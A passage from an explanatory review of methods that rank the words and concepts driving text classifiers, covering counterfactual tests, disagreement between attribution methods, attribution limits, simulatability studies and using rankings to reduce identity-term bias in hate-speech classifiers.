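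To change a concept, the researchers alter its value, recalculate every concept that depends on it and have GPT-4o write the text again. They keep the outline and the author's background the same and remove randomness from the writing. This gives an exact answer within their model of how the texts are produced, though GPT-4o may still change words in places unrelated to the concept.

They then compared methods on five classifiers. For any two changes, they checked whether a method correctly predicted which would raise each label's score more. Guessing should be right about half the time. The best method was right 74% of the time. For each text, it uses embeddings from a model trained on the same task to search a set of other generated texts for the most similar one in which the concept has the new value. Having a language model rewrite the text instead was right 49% of the time.

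This reverses an earlier result on the restaurant reviews, where texts rewritten by language models beat matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they imitate human editing, and human editors wrote the texts used as the correct answers.

The two kinds of test also measure different things. In the job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through other concepts such as education and work experience. Changing gender may therefore also change the education in the text, so a classifier that ignored every gendered word could still show an effect of gender. That effect is useful for studying who gets hired, but it would be misleading as evidence that particular words drive a label. Holding the other concepts fixed is a better way to test that.

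The researchers also tested global rankings. For one classifier per dataset, they measured each concept's average effect and compared the three strongest concepts with each method's top three. The matching method found seven of the nine. ConceptSHAP, which they ran on two of the datasets, found two of six, about as many as random picks would find, since each dataset has about eight concepts or more.

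### Chains of rewrites

All of these tests use concepts that researchers chose. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead proposes the concepts, rewrites the texts and judges the results, to explain that same model's classifications. The paper tests three models on film reviews, the patients' posts from *LIBERTy*, and choosing the better of two answers to a question.

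The model first labels the texts and lists concepts that distinguish the labels. For each text, it records which labels each concept supports. In a post about a headache, sensitivity to light might support "migraine" but not "influenza".

The model then rewrites the text to strengthen or weaken the link between one concept and one label. A program accepts the new version only if the intended link changed and at most one or two other concepts changed, depending on the setting. Otherwise, the model gets feedback and up to five more attempts. Accepted versions become the starting point for further changes, and each original text begins a chain of 11 rounds. This produces combinations of concepts that are missing from the original data.

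One of the researchers' examples shows why the second condition matters and what it can miss. To remove sensitivity to light, the model changes a headache "that gets worse in the light" to a headache "since this morning", which adds information about when the headache began. The program can't detect this addition if timing is not on the list of concepts.

An algorithm uses the original and rewritten texts to build a causal graph, a diagram with arrows between concepts and from concepts to the label. The concepts with an arrow to the label are supposed to be its direct causes. There is no known correct graph to compare it with, so the researchers tested whether these concepts predict the label better than other sets of concepts do.

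| Model | Symptoms: direct causes | Symptoms: other sets | Film reviews: direct causes | Film reviews: other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2-Flash | 67% | 61% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 59% | 84% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 56% | 80% | 75% |

The direct causes did better every time, but only by three to eight points. The comparison also favours them, because the other sets include very small ones and exclude any set that contains all the direct causes plus something else. By a fairer measure, the direct causes usually ranked among the three best sets for these two tasks.

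Predicting a label tests only association, even though the method creates its data by intervening on texts. The researchers could use the existing chains for a stronger test by checking whether each accepted rewrite changed the label, then comparing the results for direct causes with those for other concepts. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model may misjudge its own rewrites, and suggest having people or other models check its judgements.

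### Which rankings have passed a test?

The table sets the rankings against the most direct evidence that their entries affect a classifier.

| Ranking | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Single words given to a trained model | A clear effect on one dataset, very little on another |
| Regression coefficients | None needed | Exact for the regression itself |
| Combined anchors | Inserted sentences with a control word | Large effects, but only eight hand-written sentences |
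| LIME and gradients | Planted tokens | Near-perfect or poor, depending on the model and the shortcut |
| TCAV | Rewritten reviews | Direction no better than random, in a setup that put it at a disadvantage |
| ConceptSHAP | Rewritten reviews and generated texts | No better than random |
| Matching similar texts | Generated texts | Seven of the nine strongest concepts |
| BEE, X-ray notes | Inserted phrase, no control | A shift of about 2% |
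| BEE, photographs | New pictures, no control | Very large effects in three chosen examples |
| BEE, "offensive" comments | None reported | Unknown |

The evidence that particular words change labels is cleanest for combined anchors, because Mor and colleagues also tested the same sentence with a control word. The table omits HI-concept because its researchers removed concepts from rebuilt internal vectors, not from texts.

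Most of these tests examine a few entries from the top of a list, so they can show that those entries matter, but not that the first matters more than the fifth or that rejected candidates matter less. Only the work on generated texts tested the order directly.

A suitable test of the "offensive" list would insert each of its seven phrases, and a random selection of the 538 candidates that BEE left off both lists, into the same set of real comments, using the same short sentence wherever the grammar allows. If *hypocrisy* raised the margin more than *spite*, and both raised it more than the rejected phrases, the results would support the ranking. If the rejected phrases raised it just as much, the scores would describe little more than how the classifier treats isolated phrases.

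## Why do rankings disagree, and what do they leave out?

Two methods can explain the same classifier on the same comments and still rank different words highest. Part of the difference comes from what each method measures, and part from how people compare the results.

### How much explanations differ

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them thought the methods' scores were not comparable, because LIME returns regression coefficients while SHAP divides up the model's output. They looked instead at the top features, their order, and whether each counted for or against the label.

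The researchers turned these ideas into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* words that two lists have in common:

$$\mathrm{Feature\ agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

Here *T_a* and *T_b* are the top *k* words on each list. Rank agreement counts a shared word only if both lists put it in the same position. The lists *troll, silly, hate* and *hate, troll, silly* have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of 0.

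Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to an LSTM that sorts news texts by topic, and compared the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement, the share of words that appear in both lists regardless of position, was higher, for example 0.61 for two closely related gradient methods. Two random lists of 11 words from a 44-word text would have an average feature agreement of 0.25 and rank agreement of about 0.02. The researchers call the disagreement severe, but rank agreement is a strict measure, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position.

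Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared rankings of all the words in a text. They used Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.1 means that 55% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows averages for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on two sets of film reviews.

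| Methods | Single sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along the path from a blank input to the real text, and Grad-SHAP builds on it. DeepLIFT compares the model's activations with those for a reference input, and Deep-SHAP builds on that. So the only pairs that agree much are closely related methods. The low figures probably understate agreement about the words that matter, because a full ranking includes many filler words with near-zero scores, and their order is mostly noise.

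Agreement may also depend on the label. In *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026) compared the top 20 tokens from each of five explanation methods. For an abstract about a facial melanoma, pairs of methods shared about half of their words on average, and all five methods chose *metastatic*. For an abstract in the catch-all category "general pathological conditions", pairs shared less than a third on average, and no word appeared on all five lists. The classifier recognised 86% of the cancer abstracts but only 6% of the general ones, and the researchers conclude that explanations agree more where the classifier does better. However, they compared only one abstract per category, so the gap could come from those particular abstracts.

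Some methods also tend to rank certain kinds of word highly. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, examined two-word phrases such as "the ships" in a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The plain gradient ranked the noun among its top four words in 99% of these phrases. In about half of those cases, multiplying the gradient by the input selected *the* instead. For three of the six methods, about a tenth of the top words were punctuation marks, even though nearly every sentence ended in a full stop, so the full stop could hardly have helped to predict the label.

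How a method edits text has a similar effect. *LIME-LLM* (2026) reports that gradient methods concentrate credit on single tokens such as *bad*, whereas methods that rewrite whole phrases to keep them fluent spread the credit over the phrase. The two kinds of method could rank entirely different words at the top, even when those words come from the same few places in the text.

### Words that change each other's effect

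Other disagreements arise because a word has no single effect to measure. Suppose a classifier gives these invented margins for "offensive":

| Comment | Margin |
|---|---|
| He is an expert | −3.0 |
| He is an idiot | +2.0 |
| He is not an expert | −1.0 |
| He is not an idiot | −2.0 |

Replacing *expert* with *idiot* in the first comment raises the margin by 5.0, and adding *not* raises it by 2.0. If the two effects added up, the last comment would have a margin of +4.0. Its actual margin is −2.0, so the combination contributes −6.0. When *not* is present, replacing *expert* with *idiot* lowers the margin by 1.0.

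A ranked list gives each word only one number. The two effects of *idiot* average 2.0, which is 3.0 too low for the plain insult and 3.0 too high for the denial. The average also depends on the comments in the sample. If one in ten comments containing *idiot* negates it, the average is 4.4, but it would be lower on a forum where people often defend each other. The same method could therefore rank *idiot* differently for the same classifier on two websites. Malik's Urdu classifier showed this kind of swing with *thief*.

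Negation appears in the text as a word, such as "not", but other things that change a word's meaning may not. "He called me an idiot" quotes an insult to complain about it. Some people use *queer*, once mainly a slur, to describe themselves, and the word alone doesn't show who is speaking. "What a genius" can be an insult without containing an offensive word, so no entry on a list could account for the label.

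The word *idiot* could rank first both for a classifier that handles all these comments correctly and for a crude one that flags every comment containing it.

Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues describe a crude case in which their classifier labelled a study of outpatient lung biopsies "neoplasms", although the study was about the safety of the procedure. SHAP attributed the label mostly to the single word *biopsy*. The researchers call this "lexical hypersensitivity". The term seems a little harsh, since doctors often take lung biopsies to look for cancer, but the example shows how a word that is a useful sign of one topic can decide the label of a text about another.

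### Words that share credit

Words that always occur together leave a regression free to divide the credit between them in many ways. Imagine that *bleeding* and *heart* occur in a set of comments only in the political insult "bleeding heart". A bag-of-words regression needs the two coefficients to add up to 3.0, and *silly* has a coefficient of 2.0. All of these versions make the same predictions on those comments:

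| Version | *bleeding* | *heart* | *silly* | Margin added by "have a heart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Third | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
| Fourth | 5.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

Each of the three words comes first in at least one version. The versions differ only on new comments that contain one word without the other, such as a plea for a politician to have a heart, so accuracy on the original comments is no reason to prefer any of the four lists.

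Two words rarely appear in exactly the same comments, but a few comments that contain only one of them may not be enough to determine each word's coefficient reliably. Retraining on a slightly different sample could then shift weight from one word to the other while accuracy stays almost the same.

Explanation methods can also divide credit differently for the same model. In the first version, deleting *heart* has no effect, so deletion gives it a score of zero. One form of SHAP fills in missing words according to what usually accompanies the remaining ones. Given *heart*, it fills in *bleeding*, so the two words get equal credit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which this form of SHAP gave large scores to features that were completely irrelevant to the model.

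Both answers are calculated correctly. Deletion measures how the word affects this model's output, while the other score measures what someone could infer about that output from seeing the word. Only deletion helps a commenter who wants to know which word to change.

### Links the model didn't learn

Word counts and model-based rankings can also differ because a model may learn only some of the correlations in its data. Suppose every offensive comment in a training set contains an insult and is in capital letters, while every other comment is polite and in lower case. Insults and capitals predict the label equally well, so counting would rank them equally, but a classifier could rely on either one alone.

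For a simple linear classifier, the winner is whichever feature moves the embedding further. Let insults shift a comment's embedding by *a* from the midpoint between the classes and politeness by −*a*. Capitals and lower case shift it by *b* and −*b*. The average offensive comment is then at *a* + *b* and the average harmless one at −*a* − *b*, so the classifier's weights point along *a* + *b*. An insult in lower case is at *a* − *b*, and its margin is proportional to:

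$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = \lVert a \rVert^2 - \lVert b \rVert^2$$

If *a* has length 1 and *b* has length 2, the result is −3, and the classifier labels the insult harmless. If the embedding model ignored capitals, *b* would be zero and the classifier would have to rely on the insult. This calculation is exact for a classifier that assigns each text to the nearer class average, and approximate for a linear probe trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

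Experiments with the small language model Qwen3-1.7B support this account. They covered 37 text features, such as language, capital letters and lying. Each classifier was trained on texts in which two features always went together, then labelled texts in which they conflicted. A single strength score for each feature was enough to predict which one the classifier would follow for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with full fine-tuning. Capitals and the choice between Spanish and English were much stronger than lying, which was among the weakest features.

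However, a feature's strength depends on how the classifier learns. The rankings of the 37 features under probing and fine-tuning correlated at only 0.63, and the size of the shift in the embedding predicted strength much better for probes than for fine-tuned classifiers. The texts were artificial and the features overlapped completely, so one feature may not dominate as clearly in real comments, where many overlaps are partial.

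Boxo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear probes rely heavily on explicit wording. A probe like the one that BEE explains might therefore respond strongly to *troll* but weakly to a comment that belittles someone politely. A list taken from its weights would have the same bias, even if raters had found both comments equally offensive.

### When training moves the embeddings

Full fine-tuning, unlike training a probe, can change which words have similar embeddings. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa on a balanced sample of CivilComments. Before and after training, they fed it single words and checked which other words had the most similar embeddings.

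One experiment removed every harmless comment that contained *people*, so that the word always went with the "toxic" label. Another left the sample unchanged, and *Canada* moved too.

| Word | Some neighbours before | Some neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| *people* (planted link) | women, things, person, citizens | stupidity, idiots, hypocrisy, coward |
| *Canada* (no planted link) | Spain, Australia, Italy, Britain | hypocrisy, ridiculous, stupid, idiots |

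The classifier had learned to represent the ordinary word *people* much like an insult. With the planted link, its accuracy was 86.5% on test comments where the link held, but 50.3%, no better than guessing, on comments that contained *people* and did not follow the link. Training only a classification layer on frozen embeddings lowered the first figure to 75.3% and raised the second to 70.3%.

This gives a concrete reason to expect a probe and a fine-tuned model to produce different lists. BEE's list for "non-offensive" includes *People*, and its seven "offensive" entries don't include *Canada*. But the fine-tuned RoBERTa places *Canada* close to *hypocrisy*, the first of those seven entries. The comparison is imperfect because the two classifiers started from different embedding models and trained on different samples. Chew and colleagues also looked at each word on its own, as BEE in effect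 does, so the new neighbours of *Canada* don't show how much the word changes the label of a real comment.

Freezing doesn't remove every shortcut either. The frozen model still did five points worse when the link failed, presumably because its classification layer could give some weight to whatever distinguished *people* in the original embeddings.

### Words that nobody scored

Chew and colleagues could find *Canada* because they scored every token in RoBERTa's vocabulary, which has 50,265 of them. The score is the average change in predicted toxicity between a word's 100 nearest neighbours before training and its 100 nearest neighbours after:

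$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(N_i^{\text{before}}) - f^*(N_i^{\text{after}})\right|$$

Here *K* is 100, *N_i* is the *i*-th neighbour and *f\** is a reference classifier's probability of toxicity. *People* scored 28.7 for the model with the planted link and 2.8 for a model trained on unaltered comments.

BEE had only 587 candidates, and its published list doesn't show whether a missing word scored low or was never scored. Publishing the rejected candidates would let readers tell the difference.

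A larger vocabulary brings in more odd entries. Besides *Canada*, the top tokens in the toxicity data included *witches*, *sprites* and *pitches*. Human annotators agreed that a token was spurious for only five of the top ten. A ranking of single tokens also leaves out expressions such as "bleeding heart", which BEE can score as a phrase. No vocabulary of words or phrases can capture condescension, because a commenter can express it in ordinary words.

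### Concept directions that vary

Concept activation vectors avoid that problem by using example texts to define a concept, but the direction then depends on the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied one part of this dependence, the random texts that TCAV contrasts with the concept texts. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction shrinks in proportion to the number of random examples:

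$$\mathrm{Var}(v_N) \approx \frac{C}{N}$$

Here *v_N* is the direction computed with *N* random examples, and *C* is a constant that depends on the model, the layer and the training method. Using ten times as many random examples reduces the variance to a tenth. Experiments with images, tables, film reviews and models that combine images with text showed roughly the same pattern.

The TCAV score often did not stabilize in the same way. It is the share of texts whose response to the concept is positive, so it depends on the sign of each response. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 40 respond positively, 20 respond negatively and 40 would have a response of exactly zero if the direction were perfect. A tiny error in the direction makes those last 40 responses positive or negative. If they all get the same sign, the score is either 0.8 or 0.4. Using more random examples makes the error smaller,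 but the score can still switch between these values because even a very small error decides the sign.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging the scores from several independent runs, as Kim and colleagues originally did. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. If scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are equally likely, a single score typically differs from their average of 0.6 by 0.2, and the mean of 25 runs by 0.04. With a fixed number of random examples, averaging many small runs therefore gives a steadier score than one large run.

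A steady score can still be wrong, because the analysis keeps the concept examples fixed. If all the example sentences for "negative emotion" are about disgust, repeating the calculation will give a very stable direction for disgust. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier findings that different example sets for the same concept can produce quite different directions, and that the direction changes from layer to layer.

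### What attribution scores can't guarantee

Some limits remain even if the scores are perfectly stable. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

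Here *φ_j* is the score of feature *j*, *x* is the input and *X* is a baseline input. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Completeness ties the score to the baseline instead of to the change a user has in mind. Suppose two models score comments only by their exclamation marks, and the comment being explained has three while the baseline has none.

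| Exclamation marks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Completeness means the exclamation marks must get a score of 1.0 in both models. But adding another exclamation mark raises model A's output and lowers model B's, and the user can't tell from the attribution which model they have.

The theorem extends this to models with many features. It assumes that the feature can take a range of values around its current one and that the baseline includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the possible models are varied enough to include simple piecewise linear ones, as neural networks of reasonable size are. For any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between two kinds of local behaviour, the result is:

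$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

For example, a rule that has at least an 80% chance of detecting a rising output, whatever the model, can't guarantee more than a 20% chance of detecting a falling one, which is no better than guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP could still work on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether it does on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was near chance on images.

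They didn't test text, and the theorem doesn't transfer to word lists without changes. A count of exclamation marks can take many values, but a word is usually either present or absent, so there is no range of values to study. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, because attribution recovers their behaviour exactly. This exempts a bag-of-words regression but not BEE's probe, which is linear in the embedding rather than in the words. BEE's scores aren't complete attributions in any case, so the theorem neither rules out the "offensive" list nor guarantees it.

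They propose running the model on altered inputs instead. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, enough runs will detect a dependence with as much certainty as the user wants. For ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a dependence of a given size more than 90% of the time without false alarms. Comments can take fewer runs to test when the user already has particular phrases in mind. For example, inserting each of BEE's seven "offensive" phrases into 1,000 comments would take 8,000 runs, including the originals.

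### When a rough list is enough

Someone who only wants to know what to test doesn't need the exact order. If *hypocrisy* is fourth on one list and ninth on another, either list is reason enough to test it. Combining the lists from several methods reduces the chance of missing an important word, but it also leads to some wasted tests.

Rough scores can also be enough to predict labels when context rarely reverses a word's effect. The best additive fit to the four comments about experts and idiots starts at −1.5, adds 2.0 for *idiot* and subtracts 1.0 for *not*. It predicts all four labels correctly even though each margin is off by 1.5. It would do worse on borderline comments, where an error of that size could easily change the label.

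Methods agree more when they are compared by phrase instead of by word, but phrases are also easier to match by chance. Kamp and colleagues found that average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69 when they counted two methods as agreeing whenever both chose a word from the same phrase. (On this measure, 0.5 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap.) When the researchers shuffled each method's scores, the original and shuffled versions agreed at 0.56 to 0.60 for words and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases, which puts average agreement between methods only about 0.03 above chance in both cases. LIME and a version of SHAP were the exception, with agreement of 0.78 for words and 0.82 for phrases.

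Agreement also depends on how many words each method lists. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) notes that agreement generally rises as the lists approach the length of the text, since two lists of every word must match. The paper proposes choosing the number separately for each text, so that a comment with one clear insult can have a list of one word. An 80% overlap between two methods therefore means little without the length of the lists and the overlap expected by chance.

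Stability checks help show how much of a ranking to trust. A researcher could retrain a classifier 20 times on random samples of the comments and record how often each word makes the top five. If *hypocrisy* did so 19 times and *spite* eight times, it would be reasonable to report *hypocrisy* as stable and leave *spite* out. Retraining would also reveal pairs, such as *bleeding* and *heart*, that take each other's place in the ranking. It wouldn't reveal a word missing from the candidates or a probe's preference for explicit wording, because those problems would recur in every run.

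*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. This could make the model easier to describe, but it changes the model that people wanted to explain. Agreement also doesn't prove that the explanations are faithful, because two methods can share a flaw. This might be true of the closely related methods in Neely and colleagues' comparison.

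People who face conflicting explanations at work rarely have a principled way to choose between them. In a second study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about how to resolve disagreements either described arbitrary rules, such as relying on a favourite method, or said that the person didn't know. If two lists disagree about a word such as *hypocrisy*, an insertion test will usually resolve the disagreement better than a third explanation method.

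## Do ranked lists help people predict and repair a classifier?

A moderator may use a ranked list to predict how the classifier will label the next comment, and a developer may use one to stop the classifier from making a certain kind of mistake. An accurate list could still fail to help with either task, so researchers have tested both.

### Predicting the next label

An explanation's simulatability is how much it helps people predict what a classifier will do. To measure it, researchers show people some texts with the classifier's labels and explanations, then have them guess its labels for new texts. A control group sees the same texts and labels but no explanations. Participants must guess without seeing explanations for the new texts, because a highlighted insult can give away the label.

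Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested this with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with almost 90% for the classifiers, so the participants couldn't rely on their own judgement alone.

The study had 173 participants in seven groups of about 25. Each person worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, and explanations appeared only during practice. For each review, they guessed the label, then had up to three minutes to edit the text so that the classifier became less confident or changed its label. They could see its confidence change after each edit. The edits had to preserve what the review said about the stay, so changing "My husband and I" to "We" was allowed, but adding a false complaint about rude staff was not.

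Five of the groups worked with a BERT classifier. One saw no explanations, one saw highlights from LIME, and one saw highlights from Integrated Gradients. For the other two, the researchers trained a bag-of-words regression to imitate BERT's labels on about 13,700 additional reviews, where it matched BERT 88% of the time. One of these two groups saw the regression's coefficients as highlights, and the other saw the same highlights plus a global list of the 20 words with the largest coefficients for each label.

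| Explanation during practice | Labels guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| Imitation model, highlights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| Imitation model, highlights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

No explanation reliably improved people's guesses. The group with the word list guessed slightly worse than the control group but flipped far more labels. Arora and colleagues estimated this gain at 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6), after adjusting for which test reviews people received.

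This makes sense because editing requires much less knowledge than predicting. Someone who has learned from a list of 40 words that *my* and *family* count towards "fake" can lower the classifier's confidence by removing them. To guess the label, they would also need to know roughly how the rest of the review adds up, which they can't learn from the list.

The remaining two groups worked with a bag-of-words regression, and their results suggest that people often follow highlights without learning much from them. Participants flipped 37% of practice reviews when the model's coefficients were highlighted, compared with 8% for the control group. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, the rates were 16% and 15%. A short list may be easier to remember than highlights scattered across 20 reviews. About 18% of the insertions people made during the BERT test contained a word from the list.

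No group saw the list alone, so the best estimate of its value comes from comparing the two groups that saw the same highlights. Adding the list raised the share of flipped reviews by about 10 points. Surprisingly, a list taken from a crude imitation of BERT worked better on BERT than LIME, which was applied to BERT itself. Knowing which words drive a label would also help people who write fake reviews. If a site published its "offensive" list, commenters could use it to reword an insult until the classifier missed it.

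The results might also differ for offensive comments. People already know that *troll* is usually an insult, so seeing it on a list probably wouldn't change their guesses. Seeing *hypocrisy* could change them, because few people would expect a classifier to give that word alone a 99% probability of being offensive.

### Replacing people with language models

Arora and colleagues spent about $4,000 to compare a few explanations. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as participants instead, which allowed more than 24,000 tests. The main participant was GPT-4o-mini, and the classifiers sorted biographies by occupation, film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion.

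In the fullest version of the test, the language model first received a list of the most important concepts for each class, each described by the words that activated it most. It then saw 20 texts with the classifier's labels and guessed the classifier's labels for 20 more. The researchers chose the 40 texts so that the classifier mislabeled half of them. A participant who always gave the correct label would match the classifier only about half the time, and would have to learn to predict its mistakes to do better.

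When the class names were visible, explanations made no detectable difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts without using the concepts. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped. Adding explanations of individual texts brought no further benefit once the model had the global list. Results also depended on the method used to extract concepts, and two of the six methods did worse overall than no explanation. But the researchers had no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

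A follow-up, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on both parts of this result. The researchers repeated the test with four newer language models and added word attributions and written justifications. With class names visible, concepts generally improved three models' guesses by only one to three percentage points. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than without them.

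The language models mostly seemed to be classifying the texts themselves. On several datasets, they matched the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only the class names and the task. This can happen because a confusing text can mislead both models in the same way. On one set of film reviews, models given no examples or explanations identified the correct sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only about half the time. Telling the language model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

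Even a poor description of a concept did little harm. For a classifier of medical biographies, one method described its main concept for "dentist" with words such as *dentistry* and *teeth*. Another listed *scholarship* and *professor* as signs against "dentist". Both methods averaged 71.2% on these biographies.

Hiding the class names created a different problem, because knowing the names was enough to do the task. The researchers tested an "explanation" that simply gave each class's name as its concept, such as "surgeon" for Class_0. It beat every real method, though it reveals nothing about how the classifier works. An "offensive" list would have the same advantage in such a test, since anyone who saw *troll* and *hate* listed under Class_1 could guess what the class was.

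These tests used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might make better use of explanations. The type of explanation may also matter. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had a language model predict how other models would answer follow-up questions. They compared attributions put into words with justifications that the models wrote themselves. The benefit varied with the model and the format. According to Poché and colleagues, the justifications helped substantially more. But those models answered questions instead of sorting texts, so the finding may not apply to ranked lists for a classifier.

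### Reducing the influence of identity terms

Developers can also use a ranked list to decide what to change in a classifier. Kennedy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on posts from Gab, a site with a high rate of hate speech, and took 25 identity terms from its top features. The terms included *muslim*, *jews*, *gay*, *black* and *women*, and broader words such as *religion*. The researchers then used these terms to repair a BERT classifier.

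The simplest repair was to delete the terms from every post. The alternative was to leave them in and add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here *L′* is the ordinary training loss, *S* is the set of identity terms, *x* is the post, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. The sampling-and-occlusion score *φ(w)* averages the effect of the word *w* over different neighbouring words. Because the score is squared, a score of 2 adds 16 times as much to the penalty as a score of 0.5, and a negative score adds as much as a positive one of the same size.

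To measure false alarms, the researchers collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles that mention the terms. They assumed that none contained hate speech except in quotations, so nearly every flag would be a mistake. The table includes results from Purohit and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the experiment.

| Training | F1 on Gab | News articles flagged | F1 on Gab, repeated | News articles flagged, repeated |
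|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% | 60.1 | 29.5% |
| Terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 57.8 | 15.7% |
| Penalty, *α* = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 64.2 | 25.4% |
| Penalty, *α* = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | not run | not run |

Deleting the terms more than halved the false alarms, but the classifier's recall on hateful posts fell from 66.8% to 60.1%, which suggests that identity terms carry some real evidence on Gab. The stronger penalty reduced false alarms by about the same amount, and recall rose slightly to 69.4%. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that averaging over neighbouring words lets BERT respond to a harmful combination, such as a group's name followed by an insult.

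The stronger penalty reduced false alarms on news articles but slightly increased them on Gab, the site that supplied the training data. The share of flagged Gab posts that were actually hateful fell from 70% to 64%, which works out to roughly 140 false alarms among the 1,214 harmless test posts, up from about 110.

The classifier's top 20 words also changed after the penalty. Identity terms such as *jews*, *islam*, *muslim* and *mosques* dropped out, several slurs remained, and words such as *traitor*, *infection*, *poisoned* and *rotting* moved up. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned from the context around identity terms.

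The disappearance of the identity terms shows only that training worked as designed, since the list uses the same scores that the penalty pushes towards zero. Among the new entries, *infection* and *rotting* sound like dehumanising language, but *ought* and *stayed*, which rose 5,606 places, do not. Part of the change may be noise, because words at the top of one ranking tend to rank lower on another by chance. Retraining BERT without the penalty and comparing the two lists would show how much of the change is noise.

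On Gab, Purohit and colleagues got lower F1 scores throughout but found a similar pattern. They write that they could not confirm the difference in recall between the penalty and deletion, but in their results recall was clearly higher with the weaker penalty (66%) than with deletion (56%). They also say that they confirmed the improvements on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. However, the stronger penalty raised the share of flagged news articles from 8.1% to 9.1% in their repeat, whereas it cut that share from 7.7% to 4.6% in the original study. They lacked the time to repeat the penalty runs often, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence for the repair is therefore reasonably good on Gab and weak on Stormfront.

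### Retraining with BEE's concepts

Kennedy and colleagues chose their terms by hand, whereas Păduraru and colleagues used whole lists from BEE. Păduraru's team made the problem as hard as possible by removing every group of training examples that went against a spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, for example, they removed all waterbirds on land, so a classifier could fit the training photographs using the background instead of the bird. They then trained linear probes on this restricted data and tested them on all groups.

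Their penalty makes each listed phrase equally similar to the weights of every class:

$$L_{\mathrm{reg}}(b) = \frac{\tau^2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[w_k \cdot M(b) - \mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot M(b)\right)\right]^2$$

Here *b* is a listed phrase, *N* is the number of classes, and *sg* means that the training program treats the average as a fixed number. The program averages this penalty over all the listed phrases, multiplies the result by 0.1 and adds it to the ordinary loss.

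With two classes, the formula reduces to a quarter of the squared margin on the phrase read alone:

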